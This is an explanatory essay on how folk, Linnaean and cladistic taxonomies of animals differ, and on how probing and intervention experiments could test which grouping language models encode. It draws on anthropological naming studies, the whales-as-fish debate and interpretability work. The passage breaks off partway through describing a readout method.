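# Folk and evolutionary classification of animals as tests of what language models encode

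## Three ways to classify animals, and how a model's representations are tested

Everyday speech groups animals largely by how they look and where they live, while modern biology groups them by descent. The two agree on most animals. A trout is a fish under both, and a horse is not. But a dolphin is shaped like a fish and is a mammal, and a crocodile looks like a large lizard, though its closest living relatives are birds. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that contains both ways of grouping animals, and they represent each word as long lists of numbers. No published study appears to have tested whether the numbers reflect the everyday grouping, the scientific one, or both when the two disagree, so an answer has to draw on experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

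### Three classifications on one tree

Folk taxonomy is how people group and name living things in everyday speech, in any culture. "Fish", "bug" and "weed" are folk categories in English. Nobody designed these categories, and they can differ between languages.

Linnaean classification is the scheme of ranks that most people learn at school: kingdom, phylum, class, order, family, genus, species. It dates from the 1700s, before anyone understood that life evolves, and Thanukos (2009) calls the ranks subjective in *A Name by Any Other Tree*. Cats and orchids are both families, for example, but the cat family is about 30 million years old and has about 40 species, while the orchid family is about 80 million years old and has almost 20,000. Much of the difficulty in classifying birds comes from the rule that no group may sit inside another group of the same rank. Because reptiles and birds are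 both classes, birds cannot be reptiles, regardless of their ancestry.

Cladistic classification accepts only clades as groups. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, a definition that goes back to the German entomologist Willi Hennig. *Mathematical Models and Biological Meaning* (Martin and Wiley, 2008) restates it in the language of graph theory: a group is a clade if and only if it consists of a species on a family tree and everything that descends from it.

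Eight animals are enough to show how the three schemes differ. In brackets, their family tree is (shark,(salmon,(lungfish,((lizard,(crocodile,pigeon)),(cow,dolphin))))), where each pair of brackets encloses one clade. As a drawing:

```
─┬─ shark
 └─┬─ salmon
   └─┬─ lungfish
     └─┬─┬─ lizard
       │ └─┬─ crocodile
       │   └─ pigeon
       └─┬─ cow
         └─ dolphin
```

Eight animals can form 247 different groups of two or more. The tree has seven forks, so only seven of those groups are clades.

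Thanukos gives a test that needs no theory. A group is a clade if a single cut removes the whole group, and nothing else, from the tree. Crocodile and pigeon pass, as do cow and dolphin. "Reptile" in the school sense, here lizard and crocodile, fails because the cut that removes them also removes the pigeon, which a second cut must then separate. A biology textbook from Macmillan treats the need for a second cut as the mark of a paraphyletic group, one that contains an ancestor and some but not all of its descendants. "Fish" is also paraphyletic, because the last common ancestor of shark, salmon and lungfish was also the ancestor of the other five animals.

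A polyphyletic group contains members from separate branches but leaves out their common ancestor. On this tree, warm-blooded animals (pigeon, cow and dolphin) would be one, since birds and mammals became warm-blooded separately. Fish plus dolphin is another, because the dolphin evolved its fishlike shape independently and the group leaves out the land animals through which it descends from fish.

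The table below lists the animals in the order they appear in the tree. Its folk column groups them by appearance alone, so the dolphin is with the fish. Many English speakers would call it a mammal because they learned that at school.

| Animal | Folk group, by appearance | Linnaean class (older textbooks) | Closest kin among the eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shark | fish | Pisces | the other seven, equally |
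| salmon | fish | Pisces | lungfish and all below it, equally |
| lungfish | fish | Pisces | the five below it, equally |
| lizard | reptile | Reptilia | crocodile and pigeon, equally |
| crocodile | reptile | Reptilia | pigeon |
| pigeon | bird | Aves | crocodile |
| cow | four-legged beast | Mammalia | dolphin |
| dolphin | fish | Mammalia | cow |

Folk, Linnaean and cladistic classification can differ on which two of three animals belong together. For salmon, cow and dolphin, folk grouping by appearance pairs the salmon with the dolphin, while both scientific schemes pair the cow with the dolphin. An experiment on these animals therefore cannot tell a Linnaean model from a cladistic one. For lizard, crocodile and pigeon, folk and Linnaean classification both pair the lizard with the crocodile, and only cladistics pairs the crocodile with the pigeon. Salmon, lungfish and cow split the same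 way, with only cladistics pairing the lungfish with the cow. Experiments on these last two sets cannot tell a Linnaean model from one that uses folk categories.

Linnaean and folk classification group the crocodile the same way because the traditional classes rest on features anyone can see. Memorial University's *Traditional & Phylogenetic classifications of major living Amniote Classes* describes reptiles, birds and mammals in the traditional system as scaly, feathery and furry. Crocodiles also have voices and a four-chambered heart, which are oddities that need special explanations in the traditional system but are roughly what one would expect in a close relative of birds.

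The Linnaean column depends on which version of the classification is used. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) takes the groups for its image benchmark from the species list of GBIF, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, and had to combine six class names to collect "fish". The list also ranks lizards and snakes, turtles, crocodiles, and the tuatara's group as four separate classes and keeps "Reptilia" only as a synonym for them. Under that list, lizard, crocodile and pigeon belong to three different classes, so the Linnaean scheme doesn't group any two of them together. Here, "Linnaean" means the older textbook version, in which the lizard and the crocodile share a class.

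Biologists have been replacing that version since the 1960s, but it survives in popular thinking and in some older textbooks, according to Memorial University's *Monophyly Holophyly Paraphyly Polyphyly*. Both schemes sometimes appear on the same page. Animal Diversity Web's *Organismal classification* explains that the site prefers not to use ranks but keeps class, order and family as place-markers for teachers. A model trained on such text is presumably exposed to all three classifications, often without labels to distinguish them.

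### Representations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a representation, a list of numbers that the next layer uses and adds to. The list has roughly 3,000 to 5,000 entries in the models that Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) examined in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. Such a list is a vector, a point in a space with that many dimensions, so "dolphin" has a position at every layer and is nearer to some words than to others. Its position changes with the words that come before "dolphin" in the sentence.

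A direction is a line in this space along which one property varies. The distance of "dolphin" along a direction is found by multiplying each number in its representation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products. Researchers have not settled whether properties correspond to straight lines. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, treats the idea as a good approximation in some settings, with known exceptions. *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (Goodfire, 2025) reports that Evo 2, a model that learned from DNA instead of text, encodes kinship as distance along a curved surface. Where properties do correspond to straight lines, "dolphin" can lie far along both a "mammal" direction and a "fishlike" direction, because the space has thousands of dimensions.

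Researchers usually look for a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a label from representations. For an animal with representation h, the probe computes

score = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and a positive score means, say, "mammal". Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels of the training animals. The language model itself does not change. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, emphasises, researchers train the probe separately, on vectors that the finished model supplies.

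A linear probe's accuracy on its training animals is not evidence that the model encodes a category. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate eight points in any way, so a probe can reproduce all 256 ways of labelling the eight animals yes or no, including "mammal" and "has an odd number of letters". The probe therefore has to be tested on held-out animals, which were not used in training. Holding out whole branches is better, because a probe trained on herring may do well on sardines merely because the two words appear in similar sentences. Sakata and colleagues split their data this way. For places, for example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

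To compare rival classifications, it is sensible to train the probe only on animals that the classifications agree on, then apply it to the conflict cases, the animals that they place differently. If "dolphin" were in the training set with the label "mammal", its score would only reflect that label. This design can still mislead, because a probe trained to detect "fish" may instead detect "lives in water".

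Probes also need a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that labelled words by part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word.

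| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, arbitrary labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes score about equally well on the real labels. The results on the arbitrary labels show that the neural network could have reached most of that score by memorising. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a fair amount.

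Memorising helped there because the same words appeared in both training and testing. It should not help with held-out animals, so a control probe should drop to chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that, on sequences of words, a control probe predicted worse than a constant guess at the average when the training and test items did not overlap. A control probe that still scores high on held-out items is therefore a warning that one animal may be in both sets under two names, or that one label may be so common that guessing it works.

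A probe can score well by guessing when there are few possible answers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), neural-network probes for an object's colour had the right colour among their ten best guesses at least 82% of the time in each of six models, but probes with arbitrary labels did as well or better in all six. There were only about eight colours to choose from. Animal classes are also few, so a taxonomic probe runs the same risk.

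### What a model answers, what a probe can read, and what the model uses

The simplest test is to ask a model how an animal is classified. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025), models classified vertebrates correctly 95.6% of the time, with slightly higher accuracy for reptiles (96.3%) than for birds (93.9%). This is good evidence that models can produce the official classification when a question calls for it, but much weaker evidence about which grouping shapes an answer when the question does not mention classification, as when someone asks whether a disease of salmon is likely to affect dolphins.

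A probe may read a different answer from a model's representations than the model gives. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures this difference on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect by subtracting the model's accuracy from the accuracy of a linear readout of its representations. The readout matched the answer that the evidence supported much more often than the model's "yes" or "no" did. The controls were stricter than most, requiring the readout to reverse when the facts of the question reversed and readouts along random directions to stay at chance. Similarly, a model might answer "mammal" for the dolphin while its representation of the dolphin lies among those of fish, or the reverse.

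Then there is the question of what the model uses. A property can be readable from a layer and play no part in anything the later layers compute, in the way that a carbon copy can sit in a drawer after everyone has forgotten it. To find out, researchers make an intervention: they change a representation inside the model and see whether the output changes as predicted. One kind of intervention removes whatever lies along a probe's direction w:

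new h = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. In a two-dimensional toy space where "dolphin" is the point (3, 1) and the "mammal" direction is (1, 0), the removal gives (0, 1), which eliminates the mammal part and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then stops inferring that dolphins suckle their young, it was using the part that the researchers removed. If it still makes the inference, the result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the same information may survive elsewhere in the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that earlier experiments with such removals found that how well a probe reads a property need not match how much the model's task depends on it.

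Another kind of intervention replaces one category with another. For the prompt "Paris is part of", Sakata and colleagues subtracted a "part of France" direction from the representation of "Paris", added a "part of Germany" direction, and counted a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". They ran the same test on a hierarchy of organisms, and also tested whether an organism's parent category could be read from its representation. One model's readout placed "dolphin" under cetaceans and then, wrongly, under fish. For organisms, the readout from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, found the right parent category 90% of the time, and the intervention worked 65% of the time. For Qwen3 14B, a larger model from Alibaba, the figures were 80% and 12%. The two models had similar readout scores, but the directions that made Qwen's hierarchy readable had little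 effect on its answers. Sakata and colleagues suggest that whatever drives those answers may not be encoded linearly.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a successful probe supports only the claim that a property can be decoded from a given layer. On the same account, a successful intervention supports the claim that changing a given part of the representation changes the output under the test conditions. It does not show that researchers have found the only mechanism responsible, or that the effect will carry over to other prompts.

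### Dominance and coexistence

When two classifications disagree, the dominant one is whichever better predicts the model's distances, inferences or answers. Suppose that at some layer "crocodile" lies nearer to "lizard" than to "pigeon", and that other animals show the same pattern. Then the folk and Linnaean grouping dominates the cladistic one for distances at that layer, but not necessarily for answers. The same model could still answer correctly that the crocodile's closest living relatives are birds.

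Coexistence is a stronger claim than it may sound. It means that both classifications can be read from the same representations and changed separately, so that an intervention on one alters the answers that depend on it and leaves the rest alone. Two accurate probes do not establish this. Say that one probe has found a folk direction u and another a scientific direction w. Removing w from a representation h lowers the folk score by

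(h · w)(w · u) / ‖w‖²

which is zero, for an animal that has any of w in it, only if the two directions are at right angles. Folk and scientific categories share most of their members, so probes for them will tend to find nearly parallel directions, and removing one will then remove much of the other. In that case the two good scores may come from a single property that the researchers have read twice. The conflict cases are where the two can come apart.

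A model can also show both patterns at once. It might encode both an everyday grouping and a scientific one, which researchers can change separately, but use the everyday one unless a question mentions ancestry.

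## What folk naming systems share with science and where they depart from it

English speakers are awkward subjects for a study of folk taxonomy because most of them learned some biology at school. Anthropologists have instead recorded animal names in communities where Western science has had little influence on the categories people use. These categories closely match scientific ones for small groups, such as robins, but much less so for broad groups, such as birds.

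### Ranks in folk taxonomy

The anthropologist Brent Berlin proposed that people everywhere sort living things into the same few levels, or ranks. The English examples below come mostly from *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (Atran, 1998). The counts for Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, come from *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom* (Hunn, 1975).

| Rank | English examples | Tzeltal animal categories |
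| --- | --- | --- |
| Kingdom | animal, plant | 1 |
| Life form | bird, fish, bug, tree | 6 |
| Intermediate, usually without a name | frogs and toads together | 41 |
| Folk generic | robin, shark, dog, oak | 342 |
| Folk specific | poodle, white oak | 173 |
| Folk varietal | toy poodle, swamp white oak | 0 |

Most of the system consists of folk generics. Only 60% of the Tzeltal generics belong to any of the six life forms. Hunn worked mainly with six people and pooled what they knew to get these figures, so the list includes five kinds of robin although no single person named all five.

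A folk generic usually corresponds to a scientific species or genus, at least for large animals and flowering plants. This is partly because people name the living things around them, and in any one place a genus often has only one species, so "species" and "genus" refer to the same organisms there. Atran reports that 69% of tree genera have a single local species, both around Chicago and in the Petén rainforest of Guatemala. The correspondence is looser for small invertebrates, and Tzeltal, for example, has one generic for all butterflies and moths.

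*Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross, 2002) summarises studies in which Maya, Menominee (a Native American people) and other US participants sorted local species into piles, which gives a distance between any two species. The correlation between these distances and those in a scientific taxonomy averaged 0.75 at the level of folk generics, but fell to about 0.5 when higher levels were included. Squaring these figures gives a shared variation of about 56% and 25%. The scientific taxonomy was a classical one, based on appearance as well as descent, so agreement with a purely cladistic tree might well be lower.

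Much of the mismatch between folk and scientific classification comes from grouping animals that look alike. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala put swallows and swifts in one folk generic, although swallows are songbirds and swifts are not. They also group animals by danger, placing coral snakes with vipers because both are venomous.

Atran describes one of these sorting studies, in which 12 Itza' and 12 students from rural Michigan sorted the mammals of their own regions. The two groups departed from science in some of the same ways. Both put the cat family with the dog family, apparently because each family contains large, fierce predators, although dogs are more closely related to raccoons and weasels than to cats. Both also put the opossum with skunks and porcupines, although it is a marsupial and only distantly related to every other mammal in either region. Other departures were local. The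 Itza' grouped monkeys, raccoons, squirrels and other tree-dwelling animals together, and they judged the fox closer to cats than to dogs while acknowledging its doglike snout and paws.

The classification of bats shows how much broad groups vary. The Itza' class bats as birds. Tzeltal speakers consider them neither birds nor mammals and place them in no life form. Anindilyakwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, has no word for "bird" and puts birds, bats and most insects into one category of winged creatures. The Michigan students knew that bats are mammals but placed them next to rats, though bats are no more closely related to rats than to cats. Atran concludes that science education may mainly fix the labels of categories.

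### A test on bird names in three languages

Finding out which kind of scientific classification folk categories most resemble requires comparing them with more than one. *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) does this with bird names from three unrelated languages, Anindilyakwa, Tlingit (Alaska) and Zapotec (Mexico). It compares them with a phylogeny, or tree of descent, and with two editions of the Clements checklist, a standard list of the world's birds by order, family, genus and species. The 1974 edition is based mainly on what birds look like and how they behave, while the 2023 edition keeps the ranks but takes account of DNA.

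Their first analysis uses a score that Hunn devised to measure how far a folk category is from fitting one branch of a scientific classification. They work it out for *yukwurrijija*, an Anindilyakwa name that covers two species of kite, the little eagle and the black falcon, but not the brown falcon. In outline, the relevant part of the 1974 list is:

```
order
├─ family (M): two kites, little eagle    all yukwurrijija
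└─ family
   └─ genus
      ├─ black falcon (N)                 yukwurrijija
      └─ brown falcon                     another name
```

The first step is to mark the largest groups that contain only *yukwurrijija*. There are two, M and N, because the black falcon shares its genus with a bird that has another name. The smallest group containing both M and N is the order, which is one step above M and three above N. The score is the larger number, 3. In the 2023 list falcons have their own order, so the smallest group containing both is the class of birds, four steps above the black falcon, and the score is 4. A category that exactly matches one group scores 0.

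| | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 190 | 130 | 152 |
| Folk generics | 77 | 86 | 68 |
| Perfect matches, 1974 list | 55 (71%) | 76 (88%) | 51 (75%) |
| Perfect matches, 2023 list | 55 (71%) | 74 (86%) | 52 (76%) |
| Average score, 1974 list | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Average score, 2023 list | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The share of perfect matches is high but somewhat inflated, because a category that covers a single species needs only one mark and so matches automatically. The 86 Tlingit categories cover 130 species, so at least 42 categories must contain only one species. The general claim that folk generics match science better than life forms do also warrants caution, because small groups have fewer chances to mismatch.

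The first analysis gives almost no basis for choosing between the two lists. The 1974 list fits slightly better in two languages and slightly worse in the third, and the differences come from a handful of categories. For Anindilyakwa, five categories fit the 1974 list better, four fit the 2023 list better, and 68 fit both equally well. The 95% confidence intervals for the two Anindilyakwa averages overlap almost completely (0.36 to 0.82 and 0.38 to 0.84). The score is also calculated by counting ranks, so Wilson and Kemp could not apply it to the phylogeny.

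The second analysis compares pairs of species instead of categories. The 190 species form about 18,000 pairs. For each pair, a logistic regression uses a distance between the two birds to estimate the probability that they have the same name. In the checklists, distance is the number of steps up to a shared group. In the phylogeny, it is how far back the two lines of descent meet, averaged over 250 plausible trees. A fourth distance compares bodies on eleven measurements, such as mass, beak length and tail length. It is a rough measure of how similar the birds look, though it leaves out colour.

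The table gives each model's Bayesian Information Criterion, which measures how badly the model fits and adds a penalty for extra predictors. Lower is better, and by convention a difference of more than 10 is strong evidence for the model with the lower value.

| Predictor of a shared name | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,427 | 986 | 2,853 |
| Phylogeny | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
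| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
| 2023 list | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| 1974 list | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 1974 list and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

The 1974 list is the best single predictor of shared names in all three languages. Eleven body measurements predict shared names better than the phylogeny does, and adding them to the 1974 list improves the predictions in every language. For example, the little eagle and the whistling kite are fairly far apart in the 1974 list but similar in build. The list alone gives them a 39% chance of sharing a name, and adding the measurements raises this to 66%. They do share a name, *yukwurrijija*. Adding the phylogeny as well makes the Anindilyakwa model worse. It improves the other two models by about 7 points, but in those models more distant relatives are more likely to share a name, other things equal. This is hard to reconcile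 with the idea that people track kinship as such.

The scores overstate the strength of the evidence because the regression treats each pair as a separate observation, although every Anindilyakwa bird appears in 189 pairs. The advantage of the 1974 list over the 2023 list is 96 points for Anindilyakwa and 43 for Tlingit. For Zapotec, where the first analysis gave the opposite result, the advantage is only 11 points and could easily be noise.

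The phylogeny may also be at a disadvantage, regardless of how it branches, because it measures distance in evolutionary time, and two birds can look nearly the same after a long separation. Taxonomists define genera partly by judging how different birds are, as people do when they give birds folk names. The comparison between the two checklists is fairer, since both use ranks.

Still, the overall pattern appears to hold in other languages. A later preprint of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* adds Innu, Saami, Tobelo and Tzeltal, bringing the total to seven, and reaches the same conclusions.

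### Structure in the world or in the observer

There are two main explanations of why folk and scientific categories agree as much as they do. The world-centred view is that living things fall into distinct groups, which anyone who looks carefully will find. The human-centred view is that Linnaeus and Tlingit speakers agree because they had the same kind of eyes and brains.

Hunn's Tzeltal data are good evidence for the world-centred view. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement with science) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch), the Tzeltal mammal categories scored 0.07, and a preliminary figure for birds was even lower. Usefulness does not explain this, since most of the 158 Tzeltal bird categories have no known cultural significance. People seem to name birds because they are there and look different. Folk categories have also sometimes been ahead of science. Wilson and Kemp cite the Iban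 of Borneo, who have long distinguished two kinds of marang tree that Western botanists treated as one until a recent genetic study.

Wilson and Kemp favour the human-centred view. Their best argument is that if folk categories reflected the true structure of the living world, they should fit science better as science improves, but the fit has declined as taxonomists moved from visible features to DNA. The departures from science that the Itza' share with Michigan students also support this view, because evolutionary descent cannot explain why two unconnected groups of people both put cats with dogs.

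The two views conflict less than this suggests. Descent produces most of the resemblances that people notice, which is why even the phylogeny predicts shared names far better than no predictor. But some resemblances have other causes. Swifts and swallows evolved similar shapes because both catch insects in flight, and that similarity is as real as their ancestry. Folk categories follow resemblance whatever its cause, while cladistics counts only descent. On this reading, most of the agreement comes from the world itself, and the exceptions depend on what people can perceive.

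Neither view leaves much room for culture, which clearly matters in some cases. In *Folk Biology*, Atran (1999) describes the Kalam of New Guinea, who deny that the cassowary is a bird, partly because it cannot fly and partly because it is a ritually prized quarry. Relativist anthropologists stress cases like this, while universalists stress the shared ranks. Stringer (2024) argues that the two positions are compatible. This seems right, because the ranks can be universal while their contents vary.

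### Broad categories as efficient codes

If life forms match science poorly, why do so many languages have similar ones? Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, suggest that they are an economical way to talk about animals. In their model a speaker has an animal in mind and utters a word, and a listener tries to work out the animal's features from it. A good vocabulary tells the listener a lot with few distinctions. Formally, it minimises

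complexity − β × accuracy

where complexity is the information, in bits, that words carry about which animal the speaker meant, accuracy is the information that they carry about features, and β is how much accuracy matters. When β is near zero, one word for every animal is best. As β rises, a further word becomes worthwhile once β times the accuracy it adds exceeds the complexity it adds.

The data were 113 kinds of animal and 757 features that Dutch speakers had listed for them, such as "is big" and "is edible". Familiar animals had more weight. Zaslavsky and colleagues then increased β and recorded the order in which categories split off.

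1. Fish separate from all other animals.
2. "Wugs" (worms and bugs) separate. The remaining category, mostly birds and mammals, has 80% of the total weight, wugs have 14%, and fish about 6%.
3. Birds and mammals separate from each other.

They compared this sequence with one the anthropologist Cecil Brown had proposed from 144 languages. In Brown's sequence, languages first acquire words for fish, bird and snake, in any order, and later words for mammal and wug. The two sequences match only roughly. Fish come early in both, and the model ends with most of Brown's categories, but wugs appear earlier than in Brown's sequence, and the model never forms a category for snakes, although the data included some. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the Dutch features may explain the differences, and other anthropologists have criticised Brown's data as too coarse.

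The model sorted animals into fish, bugs, birds and mammals using only features that ordinary people list, without being given a family tree. A language model also learns from what people write about animals, so it could form much the same groups without being trained on biology textbooks.

### Which animals to test a model on

If text reflects how people name animals, a language model's categories should agree with both folk and scientific taxonomy at the level of robin and oak, so a model that groups one kind of robin with another gives little evidence of which taxonomy it follows. Disagreement between the two taxonomies should appear mainly in the broad groups and in the intermediate groups just below them, such as a group that puts cats with dogs. This prediction comes from studies of people, whereas a model's training text also contains a great deal of biology.

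English text may lean towards the broad groups. *Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that the most natural level for American students was "tree" and "fish", where Berlin's work would suggest "maple" and "trout". Atran and colleagues also found that, in the quotations of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, use of specific tree names such as "oak" fell by half after the 19th century, while use of "tree" fell by only 26%.

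Like the Michigan students, a model might label a bat a mammal and still represent bats as most similar to rats.

Sets of three animals, such as salmon, cow and dolphin, can test this more widely. Each set below takes two animals from a group that people made in one of the studies above and adds a third that is more closely related to one of them than the other is.

| Three animals | Folk pair, and who makes it | Older Linnaean pair | Cladistic pair |
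| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bat, sparrow, cow | bat and sparrow (Itza') | bat and cow | bat and cow |
| swallow, swift, sparrow | swallow and swift (Itza') | swallow and sparrow | swallow and sparrow |
| opossum, skunk, coyote | opossum and skunk (Michigan) | skunk and coyote | skunk and coyote |
| shrew, mouse, squirrel | shrew and mouse (Tzeltal) | mouse and squirrel | mouse and squirrel |
| bat, rat, cat | bat and rat (Michigan) | none, three orders | bat and cat |
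| lynx, coyote, raccoon | lynx and coyote (Michigan) | none, three families | coyote and raccoon |
| eagle, falcon, parrot | eagle and falcon (Anindilyakwa) | eagle and falcon | falcon and parrot |

In the first four sets, folk taxonomy differs from both the Linnaean and cladistic classifications. The last set is the only one in which the older Linnaean classification matches folk taxonomy rather than cladistics. Both group falcons with eagles, but DNA has shown that falcons are more closely related to parrots.

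Some of these would work better than others on a language model. "Bat", "swallow" and "swift" all have common meanings unrelated to animals, so they need a sentence that makes the meaning clear without mentioning classification. The lynx and the coyote replace the cat and the dog, which appear together in many sentences about pets. Quail and buttonquail look alike but are not close relatives, and they would be a poor choice because the name "buttonquail" already contains the folk grouping. The opossum, skunk and coyote are probably the best set for separating folk taxonomy from science because their names are unambiguous and share no words, and both the Itza' and the Michigan students put the opossum with the skunk. The eagle, falcon and parrot are the best set for separating cladistics from the other two, but writers have many reasons to mention eagles and falcons together, such as falconry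 and birdwatching, and a model could pair them for that reason alone.

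## Whales and dolphins: mammals that look like fish

Whales and dolphins have fins and streamlined bodies and live entirely in water, but they breathe air, suckle their young and descend from land mammals. English speakers once called them fish, and nearly all now say they are not, so everyday usage has moved towards the scientific classification. A language model's training text may contain both usages.

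### Whether the older usage was a mistake

The *Oxford English Dictionary* records a popular sense of "fish" that covers any animal living exclusively in water, including whales, starfish and crayfish. People once called the whale and the sturgeon "royal fish", and many readers of the Bible took the great fish that swallowed Jonah to be a whale. In the 19th century, a New York court had to decide whether a tax on fish oil applied to whale oil.

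In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher John Dupré argues that people who called whales fish were not wrong, because neither word is a scientific term. "Whale" leaves out dolphins only because they are too small, although toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than to baleen whales. Dictionaries define "fish" by gills and cold blood, but some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish species gets only 10% of its oxygen through its gills. If "fish" is a loose everyday word for animals that live and look a certain way, the discovery that whales are mammals shows only that some mammals are fish.

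Dupré accepts that whales are not fish today, because educated speakers don't call them fish and he thinks only usage could settle the question. He objects that speakers changed their usage for a bad reason, which was that they believed scientists had discovered what a fish is.

Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, agrees that biology does not rule out classing whales as fish, but rejects Dupré's reasons. Taylor argues that warm-blooded tuna prove little, since biologists no longer expect all members of a group to share a set of defining features. Taylor instead judges a category by whether it serves some purpose better than its rivals do. For biological purposes such as tracing how a trait was inherited, "fish" is less useful than a clade because it leaves out some descendants of a common ancestor. Scientific usage has changed too, Taylor notes, citing a 1756 work in which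 Linnaeus still classed whales as fish.

A different reply defends the modern usage as better for making predictions. Zack M. Davis (2021) argues in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* that an animal's DNA influences all of its features, while its habitat explains only some of them. Someone who learns that dolphins are mammals can infer warm blood, eyelids, milk and many details of the skeleton, but learning that they are "finned swimmy animals" reveals little more than that they have fins and swim. Davis also notes that Aristotle separated cetaceans (whales and dolphins) from fish more than two thousand years before anyone knew about evolution. This is some evidence against Dupré's account, since it shows a careful observer could see the difference without modern biology.

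In the comments on the essay, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that whales might keep evolving until they resembled fish in 99% of ways, and that ancestry would then predict almost nothing useful. Davis agreed that the mammal grouping would then stop being useful, and said that "fish" has two senses, one of which already includes dolphins. He also gave a toy example with three objects and ten features, in which the first object matches the second on three features and the third on the other seven. If the objects are a dolphin, a tuna and a cow, both pairings reflect real similarities, but pairing the dolphin with the cow predicts more.

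Davis seems right about prediction and Dupré about the word. The two claims are compatible, and both matter for language models, which learn by predicting text. Whether a model gains more from grouping whales with mammals or with fish presumably depends on what people write about whales. The mammal grouping helps it predict sentences about calves, milk and breath, and the fish grouping helps with sentences about nets, oceans and swimming.

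### Early models changed their answer with the grammar

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) tested two early language models on questions of this kind. BERT, a Google model from 2018, fills in missing words, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continues a text. Lake and Murphy gave both models sentences such as "A squirrel is a ___" and "Squirrels are ___" for 31 animals, and checked which of four category words (bird, insect, mammal or fish) each model rated most probable. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They left out reptiles because "reptile" is not a single token in BERT's vocabulary.

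| | BERT | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, singular sentence | 54.8% | 83.9% |
| Correct, plural sentence | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Animals whose category changed between the two | 51.6% | 35.5% |

BERT classified whales and dolphins as mammals when the prompt used the plural, but as fish when it used the singular. Other small changes in wording also affected its predictions. After "Sharks are fish but dolphins are", its top prediction was "mammals". When Lake and Murphy replaced "but" with "and", its top prediction became "birds", with a probability of 14%, compared with about 3% each for "mammals" and "fish".

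BERT's classification of the whale as a fish could easily be noise. BERT also classified a horse and a squirrel as birds in the singular and mammals in the plural, and no folk taxonomy puts horses with birds. Given sentences like "A wolf has ___" to complete with legs, fins or wings, it chose wings for all 19 animals tested. These errors make it unlikely that BERT encoded both a folk classification and a scientific one, with grammar selecting between them. The probabilities were also tiny. After "Dolphins are", "mammals" got 0.24% and "fish" 0.14%, so over 99% of the probability went to words that Lake and Murphy were not comparing.

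BERT's vectors for the words were no clearer. On cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, "dolphin" scored 0.40 with "mammal", 0.33 with "bird" and 0.32 with "fish". But it scored higher with "fishes" than with all three, at 0.45. Lake and Murphy concluded that BERT was too tied to specific wording to be credited with general knowledge of dolphins.

Newer models do much better than this on questions about classification, as the 2025 study of Red List species suggests. Four small models released in 2024 and 2025 provide some further evidence. Before studying the models' representations, Sakata and colleagues asked each model to choose the right parent category from a short list, and kept only the items it got right. Of 461 animals, between 354 (77%) and 389 (84%) remained, depending on the model. Guessing among five options would leave about 20%. These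 questions are harder than Lake and Murphy's because the right answer for an animal is its order, such as Cetacea for the dolphin, and not just "mammal" or "fish".

### How to read an animal's category from a model

The main experiment by Sakata and colleagues tests whether the same hierarchy can be read from a model's representations. Their reference tree groups 461 animals into 87 orders, and those orders into six broad groups, including mammals, birds, reptiles and fish. The animal names come from an earlier study that drew on WordNet, a hand-built database of English words, and Sakata and colleagues arranged them by Linnaean classification. Every item has exactly one parent, so the tree cannot place a dolphin among both mammals and fish.

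For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each representation, the method works as follows.

1. Take the representation s of the child, for example "dolphin", at layer 12. If the name has several tokens, use the last one. Take the representation o of the parent, "Cetacea", at layer 21, averaged over all its tokens.
2. Work out how a small change to each number in s would change each number at the later layer. These rates of change form a matrix. Averaging the matrices from eight training examples gives W, and a constant b makes up the remaining difference, so that the map from child to parent is R(s) = Ws + b.
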